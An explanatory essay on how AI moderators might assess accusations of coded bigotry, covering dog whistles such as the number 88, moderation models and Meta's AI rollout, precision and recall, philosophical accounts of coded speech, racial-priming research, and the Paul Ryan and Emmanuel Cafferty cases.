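# How an AI moderator should handle accusations of coded bigotry

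## What coded bigotry is and where AI is asked to judge it

Coded bigotry is hostility towards a group of people, expressed in words that most readers would take as harmless. People often accuse one another of it in politics and on social media, usually by calling a remark a "dog whistle" or saying that it repeats an old bigoted story. Even people who know the speaker find it hard to tell which accusations are right. Companies now use language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge some of these accusations. An AI moderator is a language model that judges what people have written, either to enforce a platform's rules or to answer a user's question about a single remark. Its cases usually involve a speaker, who made the remark, and an accuser, who calls it coded bigotry.

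### Open hate, implicit hate, dog whistles and tropes

Hate speech attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from toxicity, a wider category that includes all rude and unreasonable language. A furious comment about a referee, for example, is toxic but isn't hate speech. Moderation models use similar definitions. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares the policies behind several of these models. One of them, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of sensitive personal characteristics.

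Open hate speech clearly meets such a definition because the speaker uses a slur or states the hostility outright. Implicit hate speech does neither, so a reader needs background knowledge to recognize the hostility. For example, the comment "No need to tell us where the family came from" under a news story about a burglary mentions neither immigrants nor theft, but it is implicit hate speech if the commenter means that immigrants are thieves.

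The narrower term "dog whistle" refers to an expression with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, often hostile, meaning for a smaller audience, the in-group. Critics of the American right have long heard "states' rights" as code for racial segregation. Critics of the pro-Palestinian movement hear "from the river to the sea" as a call to destroy Israel, while Rashida Tlaib, a Palestinian-American congresswoman, describes it as a call for freedom and peaceful coexistence. Writers on the subject disagree about whether the speaker has to intend the second meaning.

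A trope is a recurring story or image about a group, such as the story that Jews secretly control governments. A speaker can tell that story without a code word, either by naming Jews or by leaving the villains unnamed for the audience to fill in. Tropes and code words can also combine. The phrase "international bankers," for example, is a familiar code for Jews that also evokes the story of secret control.

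The name "dog whistle" comes from opinion polling. Richard Morin, the polling director of the Washington Post, wrote that researchers used the term "Dog Whistle Effect" when respondents heard something in a survey question that the researchers did not. Political Dictionary's *Dog Whistle Politics* dates his remark to October 1988. The political sense followed in the mid-1990s, according to Merriam-Webster's *What's the Political Meaning of 'Dog Whistle'?*, although a 1947 book had already likened a speech by Franklin Roosevelt to a dog whistle pitched for farmers' ears.

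Roosevelt's message to farmers was nothing to be ashamed of, and few people today would call it a dog whistle. The Oxford English Dictionary defines a dog whistle only by its extra meaning and its target audience. *Non-toxic dog whistles?*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, objects that whoever calls a remark a dog whistle also regards the hidden meaning as shameful. That seems right, and it matters for an AI moderator because a user who asks whether a remark is a dog whistle is asking about an accusation, even when the question sounds like one about vocabulary.

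### The number 88

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism, lists the number 88 in its database of hate symbols. H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, so 88 stands for HH, or "Heil Hitler". White supremacists use it in tattoos, screen names, and the names of groups and websites, and some open or close their messages with it. ADL's *88* also lists uses unrelated to white supremacy. Amateur radio operators sign off with 88 to mean "hugs and kisses", and NASCAR fans have it on their cars because several well-known drivers have raced under the number. Many people born in 1988 also have it in their usernames.

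Most readers who see the invented username karl88 would assume its owner was born in 1988, but a neo-Nazi would see a possible comrade. If someone accuses Karl of neo-Nazism, he can say that 88 is his birth year, whether or not that is true. This lets a speaker who intends the second meaning deny it, and the denial is believable only because so many people use the number innocently.

Karl's username is a coded use if he means the greeting, and an innocent use if he means only his birth year. In a third kind, referential use, someone mentions the coded meaning to report, explain or criticise it. The ADL's entry, for example, mentions 88 many times. A filter that removed every post connecting the number with Hitler would remove warnings as well as greetings.

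People have practical reasons to write in code. *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (VOX-Pol, 2025), by Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe, examines the comments under one TikTok video, a Daily Mail clip of Elon Musk's speech and disputed gesture at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Far-right commenters used emojis, numbers and symbols, such as a taco emoji for Hispanic people, to get past content moderation and to show one another that they belonged. Some commenters explained to newcomers how to use the codes correctly, so the in-group was recruiting in public, and outsiders could learn the codes from the same thread. The study covers a single comment section, chosen because it was so busy, so it cannot show how common such codes are elsewhere.

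A moderator can know what a code means and still be unable to tell whether someone has used it. In 2018, journalists who cover extremism noticed an odd sentence in a press release from the US Department of Homeland Security. It said that out of 88 asylum claims that passed a first screening, fewer than 13 would end in a grant of asylum. Most of the release used percentages, as statistical reports usually do. Its headline had fourteen words and began with "We Must Secure", as does the fourteen-word slogan of the neo-Nazi David Lane. Hate groups combine that slogan with 88 as "14/88", according to a glossary by the investigative outlet Bellingcat. Aviya Kushner described the dispute in The Forward's *Are ‘14’ And ‘88’ Nazi Dog Whistles In Border Security Document*, and went no further than calling the statistic unusual. It might have been a coincidence, a typo or a signal. 88 has a known coded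 meaning, but readers could not tell from the release alone whether its writer had used it.

### Where the question reaches a model

On a platform, the model applies a written policy to a stream of posts. It receives each post and the policy, and sometimes the thread, the image or the account's history, if the company has built the system to supply them. Its output is short and has a fixed format. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, returns a probability that the post breaks the policy. LlamaGuard 3 returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and a category of harm. Neither output includes reasons. The platform then removes the post, shows it to fewer people, penalises the account, sends the case to a human reviewer or does nothing. A model that receives only the name karl88 has almost no evidence of what the 88 means. It has much more if it also receives Karl's feed and finds only stock-car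 photographs, or a 14 beside every 88.

Someone pastes a remark into a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and asks, "Is this a dog whistle?" The assistant has the remark as the user copied it, plus whatever the user says about who made it and where. The user is often the accuser, and may have left out the sentence before. Unlike a platform classifier, the assistant can ask what the conversation was about, search for the expression, explain both meanings, and answer "probably not, unless he also posts things like this". It cannot take the post down, but its answer affects what the user believes about the speaker and what the user does next, which could range from nothing to a complaint to the speaker's employer.

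These two settings are starting to overlap. *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) describes a support chatbot for Facebook and Instagram that can report problematic content for users and help them see why the company took down their own posts.

The third setting is public. On X, users tag Grok, the network's built-in model, beneath a post and ask it to settle a quarrel. Such a bot can have the whole thread as input, and perhaps the speaker's other public posts, so it may have more context than a chat assistant would. But its reply is usually brief, and it doesn't ask questions first. The speaker, the accuser and onlookers all read the same reply about a named person, and the side it favours will quote it. A mistaken reply can publicly label an innocent speaker a bigot, or give a real bigot a verdict to cite against the next accuser.

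### AI moderation at the end of 2026

For most of the past decade, researchers and many publishers relied on older tools such as Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gave text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool, report that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, with no information about the sender, the target or the conversation. A message containing "88" would get the same score whether a neo-Nazi or a radio amateur sent it. The tool also systematically missed implicit hate speech.

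Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. Jigsaw says it is ending Perspective because AI has advanced and fewer customers want a standalone tool for this job.

Platforms are turning instead to language models that follow a policy written in ordinary words. Jigsaw had to retrain Perspective to keep up with new slurs and codes, whereas a platform using one of these models can rewrite a paragraph of its policy. This should suit coded language, since the paragraph can list the current codes together with their innocent uses. But Chance and Chang point out that no written policy foresees every case, so the model has to fill the gaps each time it applies one. They tested this with slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, which resemble dog whistles in that one word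 has two opposite uses. Adding explicit definitions to the instructions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Improving the written policy may therefore help less than a platform hopes.

Meta is moving more of its content moderation to AI across its apps. In May 2025 it wrote in a quarterly report that language models were starting to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas" (quoted in OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, 2025). In March 2026 it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI for content enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It would deploy each system only after that system had consistently outperformed current methods. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported the same day that Meta is building the new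 tools on large language models. People will keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

Meta also says that the new systems can adapt to "rapidly changing and regionally specific code words, emoji meanings, and slang", an ability that judging coded bigotry requires. But the test results in the announcement concern scams, impersonation of celebrities, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, and Meta gives no figures for code words. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took a different view the following week. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed much of the plan but wrote, also without giving figures, that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language". They asked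 Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight.

Meta's rollout of AI moderation has moved faster than "the next few years" suggests. By June 2026, language models had replaced about half of all human review requests, and Meta aimed to reach nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Critics inside the company said the rollout was too fast, the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and Meta had too few measures of their performance. Meta rejects this criticism. Its own tests since March show the models making 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and catching 10 percent more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

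Both sides could be right, because an average over all of Meta's policies can improve while the models do badly on one rare and difficult kind of post. Neither percentage measures coded language separately from nudity or spam.

### Two kinds of error

The employees were complaining about harmless posts that the models removed, while Meta was pointing in part to violations that the models caught. A system can be good at catching violations but bad at leaving harmless posts up, or the reverse. A false positive is an innocent remark that the AI moderator judges to be coded bigotry, and a false negative is coded bigotry that it judges to be innocent.

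Suppose a platform collects 100 posts that contain the number 88. (All the figures are invented.) Ten are coded uses and 90 are birth years, racing cars and the like. The base rate, meaning the share of posts of this kind that are in fact coded, is therefore 10 percent. An AI moderator goes through them with these results:

| | Flagged as coded | Passed as innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded use | 8 | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
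| Innocent use | 9 (false positives) | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of coded posts that the moderator flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are coded, here 8 out of 17, or 47 percent. Recall matters to someone worried about neo-Nazis on the platform, while precision matters to someone born in 1988, because more than half of the flagged users did nothing wrong. The overall success rate doesn't show these errors. The moderator got 89 posts out of 100 right, but a program that never flagged anything would have got 90.

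Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, which is separate from the model's skill. The same moderator still catches 80 percent of coded posts and wrongly flags a tenth of innocent ones. If 50 of 100 posts are coded, it catches 40 and wrongly flags 5, so precision rises to 89 percent. If only 10 of 1,000 posts are coded, it catches 8 and wrongly flags 99, so precision drops to about 7 percent.

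Perspective had a version of this problem built in. Jigsaw scaled its scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half not, and Hartmann and colleagues note that no real collection of text has a mix like that. How often the number 88 is used as bigoted code varies enormously from place to place. On a forum for stock-car fans, nearly every 88 is innocent, so almost everyone flagged by an AI moderator with the error rates in the table would be an innocent fan.

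## Identifying exactly what is being alleged

Precision and recall only make sense if each post is either coded or innocent, and accusations are seldom that clear-cut. Quillette's *Whistling in the Dark* (2023) observes that "That's a dog whistle" is a serious charge, and cites a series of headlines that make it. Their targets include the Republican Nikki Haley and a tweet by Britain's Labour Party about the Conservative politician Rishi Sunak. People also use the label for remarks that hide nothing. *Dog whistling and democracy* (Tillyris, 2023) gives the example of Boris Johnson, who compared veiled women to letterboxes and bank robbers. An AI moderator can judge that remark as an open insult without considering whether it is coded.

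When a remark isn't openly hostile, the accuser may be making any of five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| What the accuser may be claiming | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The expression has a coded meaning somewhere | Members of an in-group use the code or explain it to one another | Only accusers ever mention the supposed code |
| This speaker meant the coded meaning | An admission, a private remark, other codes beside it | An ordinary reason for the wording, or signs that the speaker didn't know the code |
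| Some listeners will hear it, whatever the speaker meant | Replies from the in-group, or experiments that change only the expression | An audience that doesn't know the code, or experiments that find no difference |
| The statement resembles a bigoted trope | Specific features in common with the trope | Ordinary statements on the same subject share those features |
| The speaker is a bigot | A record of hostile words or acts towards the group | A long record that points the other way |

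Accusers often prove one of these claims and then assert another. The ADL's entry on 88 shows that the number has a coded meaning somewhere, but it contains no information about Karl.

A speaker can also intend to send a racist message and fail. In *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, Anne Quaranto imagines a speaker who hopes to send one by saying "states' rights" to people who know only British English, none of whom receives it. Another of her speakers has learned that "welfare" can carry a racist message, but misremembers and says "Social Security", which carries none.

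Conversely, a speaker can send a coded message by accident. American opponents of abortion often cite Dred Scott, the 1857 Supreme Court ruling that no Black person could be a US citizen, as an example of a bad decision that had to be undone. Denouncing the ruling has therefore become a way to signal opposition to abortion. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, imagines a left-wing candidate who hears an opponent denounce Dred Scott, worries about seeming to support slavery, and denounces it too. Some listeners will then wrongly believe that the candidate opposes abortion. Both sides can likewise be right about "from the river to the sea", because some listeners do hear a call to destroy Israel even though Tlaib may sincerely mean peaceful coexistence.

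Resemblance to a trope proves little about intent, because people can make similar statements for different reasons. Testing the inference requires comparing the statement with innocent ones of the same form. Even when someone does use a code, they may not share the prejudice it appeals to. A politician who feels no hostility towards a minority may use one to win votes from people who do. A bigoted speaker can also use a known symbol innocently, as when a neo-Nazi born in 1988 puts 88 in a username because of the year.

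### How dog whistles work

Philosophers and linguists disagree about what happens when someone hears a dog whistle, and their disagreements affect what an AI moderator should look for.

Saul classifies dog whistles as overt or covert, and as intentional or unintentional. An overt dog whistle carries a message that the in-group consciously recognises and everyone else misses. A covert dog whistle influences people without their noticing it. Her example of an overt, intentional dog whistle comes from George W. Bush's 2003 State of the Union address, in which he said there was "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most viewers heard ordinary political uplift, but fundamentalist Christians recognised the phrase as a reference to the power of Christ.

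Her best-known covert example is an advertisement from the 1988 presidential campaign of Bush's father. It attacked his opponent, Michael Dukakis, over a scheme that gave prisoners temporary leave. One of them, Willie Horton, raped a woman and stabbed her partner while on leave. The ad never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who is Black. Racially resentful voters became more likely to favour Bush as they saw more of the ad, and this link weakened after Jesse Jackson called the ad racist. Saul concludes that the ad had worked on people who would have rejected an openly racist appeal. Reporters repeatedly replayed it in stories about crime and negative campaigning. She counts those broadcasts as unintentional dog whistles, because most of the reporters did not mean to stir up racial attitudes.

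Saul's overt and covert dog whistles require different evidence. Neo-Nazis can explain what 88 means, and some do. But nobody can report hearing a covert dog whistle, because it works only on people who don't notice it. An AI moderator that searches for in-group members explaining "inner city" to one another will probably find nothing, and that proves very little, because evidence of a covert dog whistle has to come from polls and experiments.

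Saul also notices that a fundamentalist could take Bush's phrase to mean that the power in question was Christ's, or could simply conclude that Bush was one of them. *Dogwhistles as Inferences in Interaction* (Breitholtz and Cooper, 2021) builds on a game-theoretic account by the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready, who draw this distinction more generally. Some dog whistles only signal who the speaker is, while others also change what the message says. An 88 in a username only signals who the speaker is. The taco emoji that far-right commenters used for Hispanic people changes the message, since "deport the tacos" is nonsense until the reader swaps in the coded meaning. A moderator could check for codes that change the message by making the same swap and seeing whether the sentence makes more sense. This check doesn't work for a username like karl88, because it isn't part of a sentence.

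Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, goes further and denies that expressions such as "inner city" have a hidden meaning at all. If "Black" were part of what the phrase means, then "food stamp programs help many inner city families, most of whom are white" ought to sound contradictory, as "John stopped smoking; he never smoked" does. It doesn't. Khoo's explanation is that listeners supply the race themselves:

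1. The speaker says that a program will help people in the inner city.
2. The listener already believes that people in the inner city are mostly poor and Black.
3. The listener infers that the program will help poor Black people, and judges it accordingly.

Khoo's main evidence is a 2007 experiment by Ismail White. White first measured participants' racist stereotypes by asking how well words such as "lazy" and "hardworking" described Black and white people. The participants then read an invented news story about two congressmen debating welfare. One version said that food stamps helped "inner city" families, and the others said "African American", "poor" or just "American" families. Among white participants, prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps only in the "inner city" version. In that version, the most prejudiced were less than half as supportive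 as the least prejudiced. The phrase had this effect even though the congressman who used it was a Democrat defending food stamps.

Khoo's account seems right for "inner city" but wrong for 88, because people can't infer a reference to Hitler from stereotypes about numbers and have to be taught the code. A glossary is therefore good evidence about the meaning of 88, whereas an entry for "inner city" would record what many Americans believe about cities.

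Quaranto explains coded speech through the community's practices instead of the listener's reasoning. In her account, an expression can work as covert code when two practices for using it fit the same situations, one known to every competent speaker and the other only to some. For example, some American hospitals page "Dr. Strong" when they need security guards to deal with a violent patient, and visitors hear a doctor's name. If a new receptionist who doesn't know the code pages a real Dr. Strong, the guards will come regardless of what the receptionist meant. Quaranto's account also explains why a phrase can work as code in one context but not in another. When constitutional lawyers discuss whether states may require face masks, "states' rights" may have no coded use, even if many racists have used the phrase elsewhere.

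### Whether the speaker has to mean it

Ian Haney López, a law professor at Berkeley and author of *Dog Whistle Politics*, treats intent as essential. Exploring the Problem Space's *Ten Definitions of Dog Whistles* gives his definition as "coded racial appeals that carefully manipulate hostility toward nonwhites", and careful manipulation is deliberate. He has good evidence of intent for some of his cases. Richard Nixon campaigned on "law and order", and Haney López calls race the "intentional subtext" of that appeal. In a passage quoted by The Ringer, he cites Nixon's private delight at one of his own commercials, which Nixon said was all about law and order and "the damn Negro-Puerto Rican groups out there". The sociologists Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer, who have run experiments on how white Americans respond to such messages, also include intent in their definition.

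Saul and Quaranto do not think a dog whistle has to be intentional. Saul calls a dog whistle unintentional when someone unwittingly uses words or images that would be a dog whistle if used on purpose, and the effect is the same. She accepts that these speakers have been manipulated themselves, but still holds them accountable for the effects of what they say. Quaranto argues that intention is neither necessary nor always sufficient. She would ask more of politicians than of private citizens, because public representatives have a duty to find out how different audiences will take a phrase.

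Ordinary usage favours Haney López. Quaranto herself grants that it seems wrong to accuse people of something sneaky when they had no wish to deceive, much as "lying" is the wrong word for an honest mistake. A definition based on effects also covers much ordinary speech. Saul describes an experiment by Nicholas Valentino and colleagues, who showed people a campaign ad attacking wasteful government programs. Even when the ad used neutral pictures, such as medical files and the Statue of Liberty, racial resentment influenced viewers' choice of candidate more than it did among people who saw no political ad. Saul concludes that "government spending" is now a covert dog whistle, but adds that a country has to discuss what its government spends. If she is right, every budget debate contains dog whistles, and the label can't by itself be a reason to delete a post or think badly of its author.

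Much of this dispute is about whether the term "dog whistle" implies intent, and an AI moderator answering a user can usually avoid the term. It can say, "She may not have meant it, but some people will hear it that way," which both sides could accept. A platform can't avoid the term as easily. If its policy prohibits dog whistles without mentioning intent, the model has to decide whether intent is required each time it applies the rule, and it may decide differently from one post to the next.

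### When sounding like a dog whistle becomes the offence

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accepts that dog whistles exist but thinks the accusation no longer depends on finding one. In a passage quoted in *Dog Whistles are stupid*, a Straight Dope message board discussion, he says people first objected to racist statements, then to statements implying that the speaker was racist, and finally to statements that merely sound as if they could imply it, even when nobody believes they do. "Saying things that sound like dog whistles has itself become the crime," he writes. He proposes judging politicians by what they say they believe and what they have supported in the past.

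The discussion concerned Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump who had accused a reporter of "cosmopolitan bias". "Cosmopolitan" has long been a hostile word for Jews. The person who opened the thread argued that a secret signal is a stupid one if half the news media spots it at once. Others replied that the point of a code is deniability, and that secrecy hardly matters. A fan of *The Simpsons* admitted to using the show's invented words without thinking of the show, and guessed that Miller had picked up "cosmopolitan" from white nationalists in the same way. The fan added that this wouldn't be any better. If so, Miller did not intend the coded meaning, but his use of the word is still evidence about what he reads and whom he talks to.

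The main reply to Alexander is that effects on listeners matter whatever the speaker intended. White's fictional congressman sincerely wanted to protect food stamps, but his wording made prejudiced readers less willing to pay for them, which an honest speaker would want to know. This is a good reply, but it defends only the claim about listeners. Alexander objects to people who establish that a phrase sounds bad and then treat the speaker as a bigot, and White's experiment doesn't support doing that.

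Alexander's test can fail when politicians hide what they think. Nobody could have learned from Nixon's official platform what he said about his commercial. Still, for most of the people an AI moderator will judge, past statements are better evidence of character than a single phrase. Khoo, who thinks politicians do speak in code, is similarly cautious in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. He wants people to call out coded racism but not to widen the social norm against racism to cover implicit violations, because resentment of a stricter norm could weaken the norm itself.

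Other sceptics point to double standards. Doyle, in *‘Dog whistles’ are not real*, writes that activists only ever hear dog whistles from their opponents. Doyle says critics accused Boris Johnson of one when he mentioned Barack Obama's part-Kenyan heritage, but nobody complained when the Guardian mentioned it too. Imagining the same words from a political ally is a useful check on any accusation, but the comparison has to include the whole sentence. Johnson went beyond mentioning Obama's heritage when he wrote that some people saw the removal of a bust of Churchill from the Oval Office as a sign of the "part-Kenyan" president's "ancestral dislike" of the British empire.

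### Paul Ryan's "inner cities"

On March 12, 2014, Paul Ryan, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, discussed poverty on Bill Bennett's radio show. He spoke of a "tailspin of culture in our inner cities, in particular", with men out of work and whole generations who didn't even think about working. *Were Paul Ryan's poverty comments a 'thinly veiled racial attack'?* (Kertscher, 2014) prints the surrounding conversation.

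Ryan's critics accused him of different things. Barbara Lee, a Democratic congresswoman, said that "inner city" and "culture" were code words for what he really meant, "black". That is a claim about his meaning. The Congressional Black Caucus (2014) wrote to Ryan that the comments were highly offensive and that a serious conversation about poverty should not begin with stereotypes. The letter doesn't mention codes. Haney López responded with an essay whose title asks whether Ryan is a racist. Ryan said that he had been inarticulate and that the remark had nothing to do with race. An AI moderator could rewrite the quarrel as five claims that someone could check:

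1. Many Americans associate the phrase "inner city" with Black people.
2. Ryan chose the phrase to make his listeners think of Black people.
3. Some of his listeners did think of Black people, and judged poverty programs accordingly.
4. His statement resembles the stereotype that Black people are poor because they are lazy.
5. Ryan is hostile to Black people or thinks them inferior.

The evidence for the association is good. White's experiment supports it, and so does one by Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley that Saul describes. They asked people whether to spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on programs against poverty. For half of the participants, they changed the wording to "violent inner city criminals". Racial attitudes predicted the answers only when the question included "inner city". If Khoo is right, this is an association rather than a second meaning, but Lee's complaint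 doesn't depend on the difference.

It is much harder to tell whether Ryan meant it. He singled out inner cities "in particular", which fits badly with his later explanation that he was also talking about rural poverty. He cited Charles Murray, a co-author of *The Bell Curve*, which is notorious for its claims about race and intelligence. But Murray's 2012 book *Coming Apart* is about white Americans who have stopped working, and Ryan cited the political scientist Robert Putnam alongside him. The conversation was unscripted, and Bennett had raised the subject by asking who teaches boys to work. Khoo's essay states flatly that Ryan used "inner city" as code for "Black", but the steps it sets out show only how a listener could get from one to the other. They also begin with a "culture problem of laziness", and "laziness" is Khoo's word, although Ryan's line about men not thinking about working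 comes close. The interview alone does not settle the matter, though drafts, private messages or a habit of using the phrase only where race was relevant would help.

Judging by the two experiments, some listeners probably made the connection. But both measured averages across groups, and neither involved Bennett's audience.

As for the stereotype, Ryan did explain a group's poverty partly by its attitude to work. He also blamed welfare rules that discourage work, and urged people in the suburbs to become mentors. Rich Lowry, in *Paul Ryan's white hood* (2014), defended him by quoting Obama's statistics on absent Black fathers and on young Black men who were neither in school nor working. The comparison shows that people with no hostility to Black Americans raise the same subject. But none of the passages Lowry quotes mentions generations who don't think about working, which is the part of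 Ryan's remarks that sounds most like the stereotype.

The interview contains almost no evidence that Ryan is a bigot. Judging whether he is one would require looking at his record over many years, and even some of his critics did not claim to know. In *Is Paul Ryan Racist?*, Haney López says that Lee was right to respond forcefully, and hopes that Ryan will now think twice about such rhetoric, "or, if Ryan is to be believed, then think for the first time".

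## How sure to be before acting

An AI moderator judging Paul Ryan's interview in 2014 would have had to decide whether to act on his remark without knowing what he meant, since it could not have waited for his drafts or private messages to turn up. How sure it needs to be before acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who is harmed.

A false positive mostly hurts one identifiable person, who may lose a post, an account or a job. The harm from a false negative is more spread out. Members of the targeted group have to read the remark, and other readers may think less of the group. Political scientists have been testing the effect on other readers since the 1990s and still disagree about it.

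### Whether coded messages change opinions

Most of this research tests a theory by Tali Mendelberg, a political scientist at Princeton. She argues that white Americans broadly accept a norm of racial equality, so they reject a message once they notice that it is racist. If the message is coded, they may not notice, and it can make their existing prejudice count for more when they judge a policy or a candidate. Researchers call this effect racial priming.

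*Executing Hortons* (Mendelberg, 1997) tested the idea on 77 white students at the University of Michigan. Several weeks beforehand, the students had answered a questionnaire that measured prejudice, and Mendelberg picked participants whose scores were in the top and bottom tenths of the class. She randomly assigned them to see either a 1988 news story about Willie Horton or one about pollution in Boston Harbor, which also included criticism of Dukakis. Afterwards she asked what they thought of government policies to help Black Americans.

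Among students who watched the Boston Harbor story, the prejudiced ones scored 25 points higher than the unprejudiced ones on a 0-to-100 scale of opposition. Among those who watched the Horton story, the gap was 40 points. The Horton story made no such difference to their views on defence or imports. Mendelberg also tested the Bush campaign's claim that the Horton story was about crime. Students who watched it did not rate crime as a more serious problem, and those who already worried about crime did not become keener on the death penalty or police spending. This is good evidence that the story worked through race. But the sample was small, and the 15-point increase in the gap has a standard error of 8 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to about 30 points.

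In the 2001 book *The Race Card*, Mendelberg reported that coded racial appeals prime racial resentment and open ones don't. Huber and Lapinski's *The “Race Card” Revisited* (2006) challenged this with two experiments on more than 6,300 people. Some participants saw an ad against welfare that showed a Black woman receiving it. Others saw the same woman while the narrator complained that "too many welfare recipients, especially blacks," were taking advantage of taxpayers. People tended to reject the open version, but the coded version was no better at priming their prejudice.

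Mendelberg replies in *Racial Priming Revived* that Huber and Lapinski's experiments went wrong. She points out that they asked about racial attitudes just before showing the ads, which may have put race in everybody's mind, including the control group's. She also suspects that many participants never saw an ad. In another study that Lapinski co-wrote, using the same web television system, technical faults kept the ad from at least 62 percent of the first wave of participants. In *Testing the Implicit-Explicit Model of Racialized Political Communication*, Huber and Lapinski (2008) call her concerns unfounded and say that the studies supporting her have serious flaws.

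The complaint about question order seems the stronger of the two, because Huber and Lapinski had acknowledged that risk themselves, whereas the missing ads are inferred from a different study. Mendelberg also lists 17 studies, four of them her own, that did find an effect, with more than 5,000 participants between them. Most of the 17 used pictures, often of Black crime suspects. Only four tested words alone, which are what an AI moderator usually has to judge.

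The effects also vary a lot in size. In an experiment on 289 people in Los Angeles, crime news with minority suspects cut Bill Clinton's lead over Bob Dole by 22 points. In the largest study on the list, with 2,331 participants, a Black suspect's mug shot moved white viewers' opinions about the causes and punishment of crime by only 4 to 6 points. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different outcomes, but small experiments often exaggerate effects, so the lower figures are probably the safer guide.

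Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer ran a newer test, which Brown University (2019) describes. They measured the racial resentment of more than 800 white Americans and then waited about two weeks, which avoids the problem with question order. Each participant then read one of three short, unattributed political statements. The coded statement was Ronald Reagan's, about welfare, "inner cities" and absent fathers. The open one was an attack on food stamps by the American Freedom Party, a racist group. The control was a senator's complaint about "global warming alarmists".

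The coded statement turned people against welfare, but mainly white liberals with high racial resentment, who make up about 3 percent of the US population. Conservatives' views did not change, perhaps because they were already familiar with such messages. In a second experiment, the same kind of liberal became more supportive of gun control after reading a coded message about guns. Wetts wrote in Talking Points Memo that the results need further study because the researchers had not predicted them. An unexpected effect in one subgroup is often a fluke, although finding it twice makes that less likely. The openly racist statement also turned the resentful liberals against welfare, even though participants overwhelmingly agreed that it was offensive and it should have backfired according to Mendelberg's theory.

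In *The changing norms of racial political rhetoric*, Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek (2018) go further and write of "the end of racial priming". Nicholas Valentino's earlier experiments had supported the theory. But in four nationally representative experiments, racial attitudes strongly influenced political judgments whether people read a coded racial message, an open one or none at all. Many participants recognised the hostility and were no longer angry about it. If this is right, a coded message adds little, because prejudice already has its full effect without one.

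How sure a moderator should be before acting may depend on which group the message targets. *No, You're Playing the Race Card* (Reny, Valenzuela and Collingwood, 2019) reports experiments run before Donald Trump's rise and after his victory. In them, Mendelberg's distinction between coded and open appeals always failed for messages against Black people but consistently held for messages against Latinos.

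It is also unclear whether effects seen in an experiment add up over time. In *Trumping the Equality Norm*, Anspach (2021) showed each participant one of three Trump tweets. Both the coded tweet and the openly racist one made racially resentful readers more likely to describe Black Americans in harsh stereotypes. But Hopkins and Washington, whose study is quoted in *With the rise of Trump, the fall of racial prejudice?* (Bownds, 2019), surveyed a panel of Americans 13 times between 2008 and 2018 and found that, by most measures, white Americans expressed less prejudice after the 2016 election than before it.

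So coded messages have probably changed some people's opinions some of the time, and researchers still dispute whether the coding itself matters. None of these experiments measured the effect of a post by an ordinary user with 200 followers. One such post can hardly move public opinion, though thousands might. The experiments also didn't measure effects on the people a remark is about, or on newcomers who learn a code from it, as some did in the TikTok thread in the VOX-Pol study. Missing one coded post therefore usually does little harm, but it can do a lot when the speaker has a large audience or is recruiting.

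### Emmanuel Cafferty's hand

On June 3, 2020, Emmanuel Cafferty was driving home in a truck owned by his employer, San Diego Gas & Electric, with his left hand hanging out of the window. He had just left a shopping centre where people were holding a Black Lives Matter protest. Another driver photographed his hand, which seemed to be making the "OK" sign, posted the picture on Twitter, called the sign a white-power gesture and urged the company to act.

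Two supervisors came to Cafferty's home that evening to collect the truck, his laptop and his badge, according to the San Diego Reader (2020). The company fired him within a week. Cafferty, who is mostly of Mexican descent, said he had been cracking his knuckles. By June 15 his accuser had told a reporter that he must have been "spun up" when he posted the picture, but the company did not take Cafferty back.

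The company says the gesture was only the start of its investigation. It also cited that Cafferty was still on probation, could not satisfactorily explain why he was near the protest, had engaged with the man who photographed him, and had not reported the encounter. The last two reasons would not exist if nobody had accused him. The first two could be ordinary grounds for dismissing a new employee, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have acted on them without the photograph.

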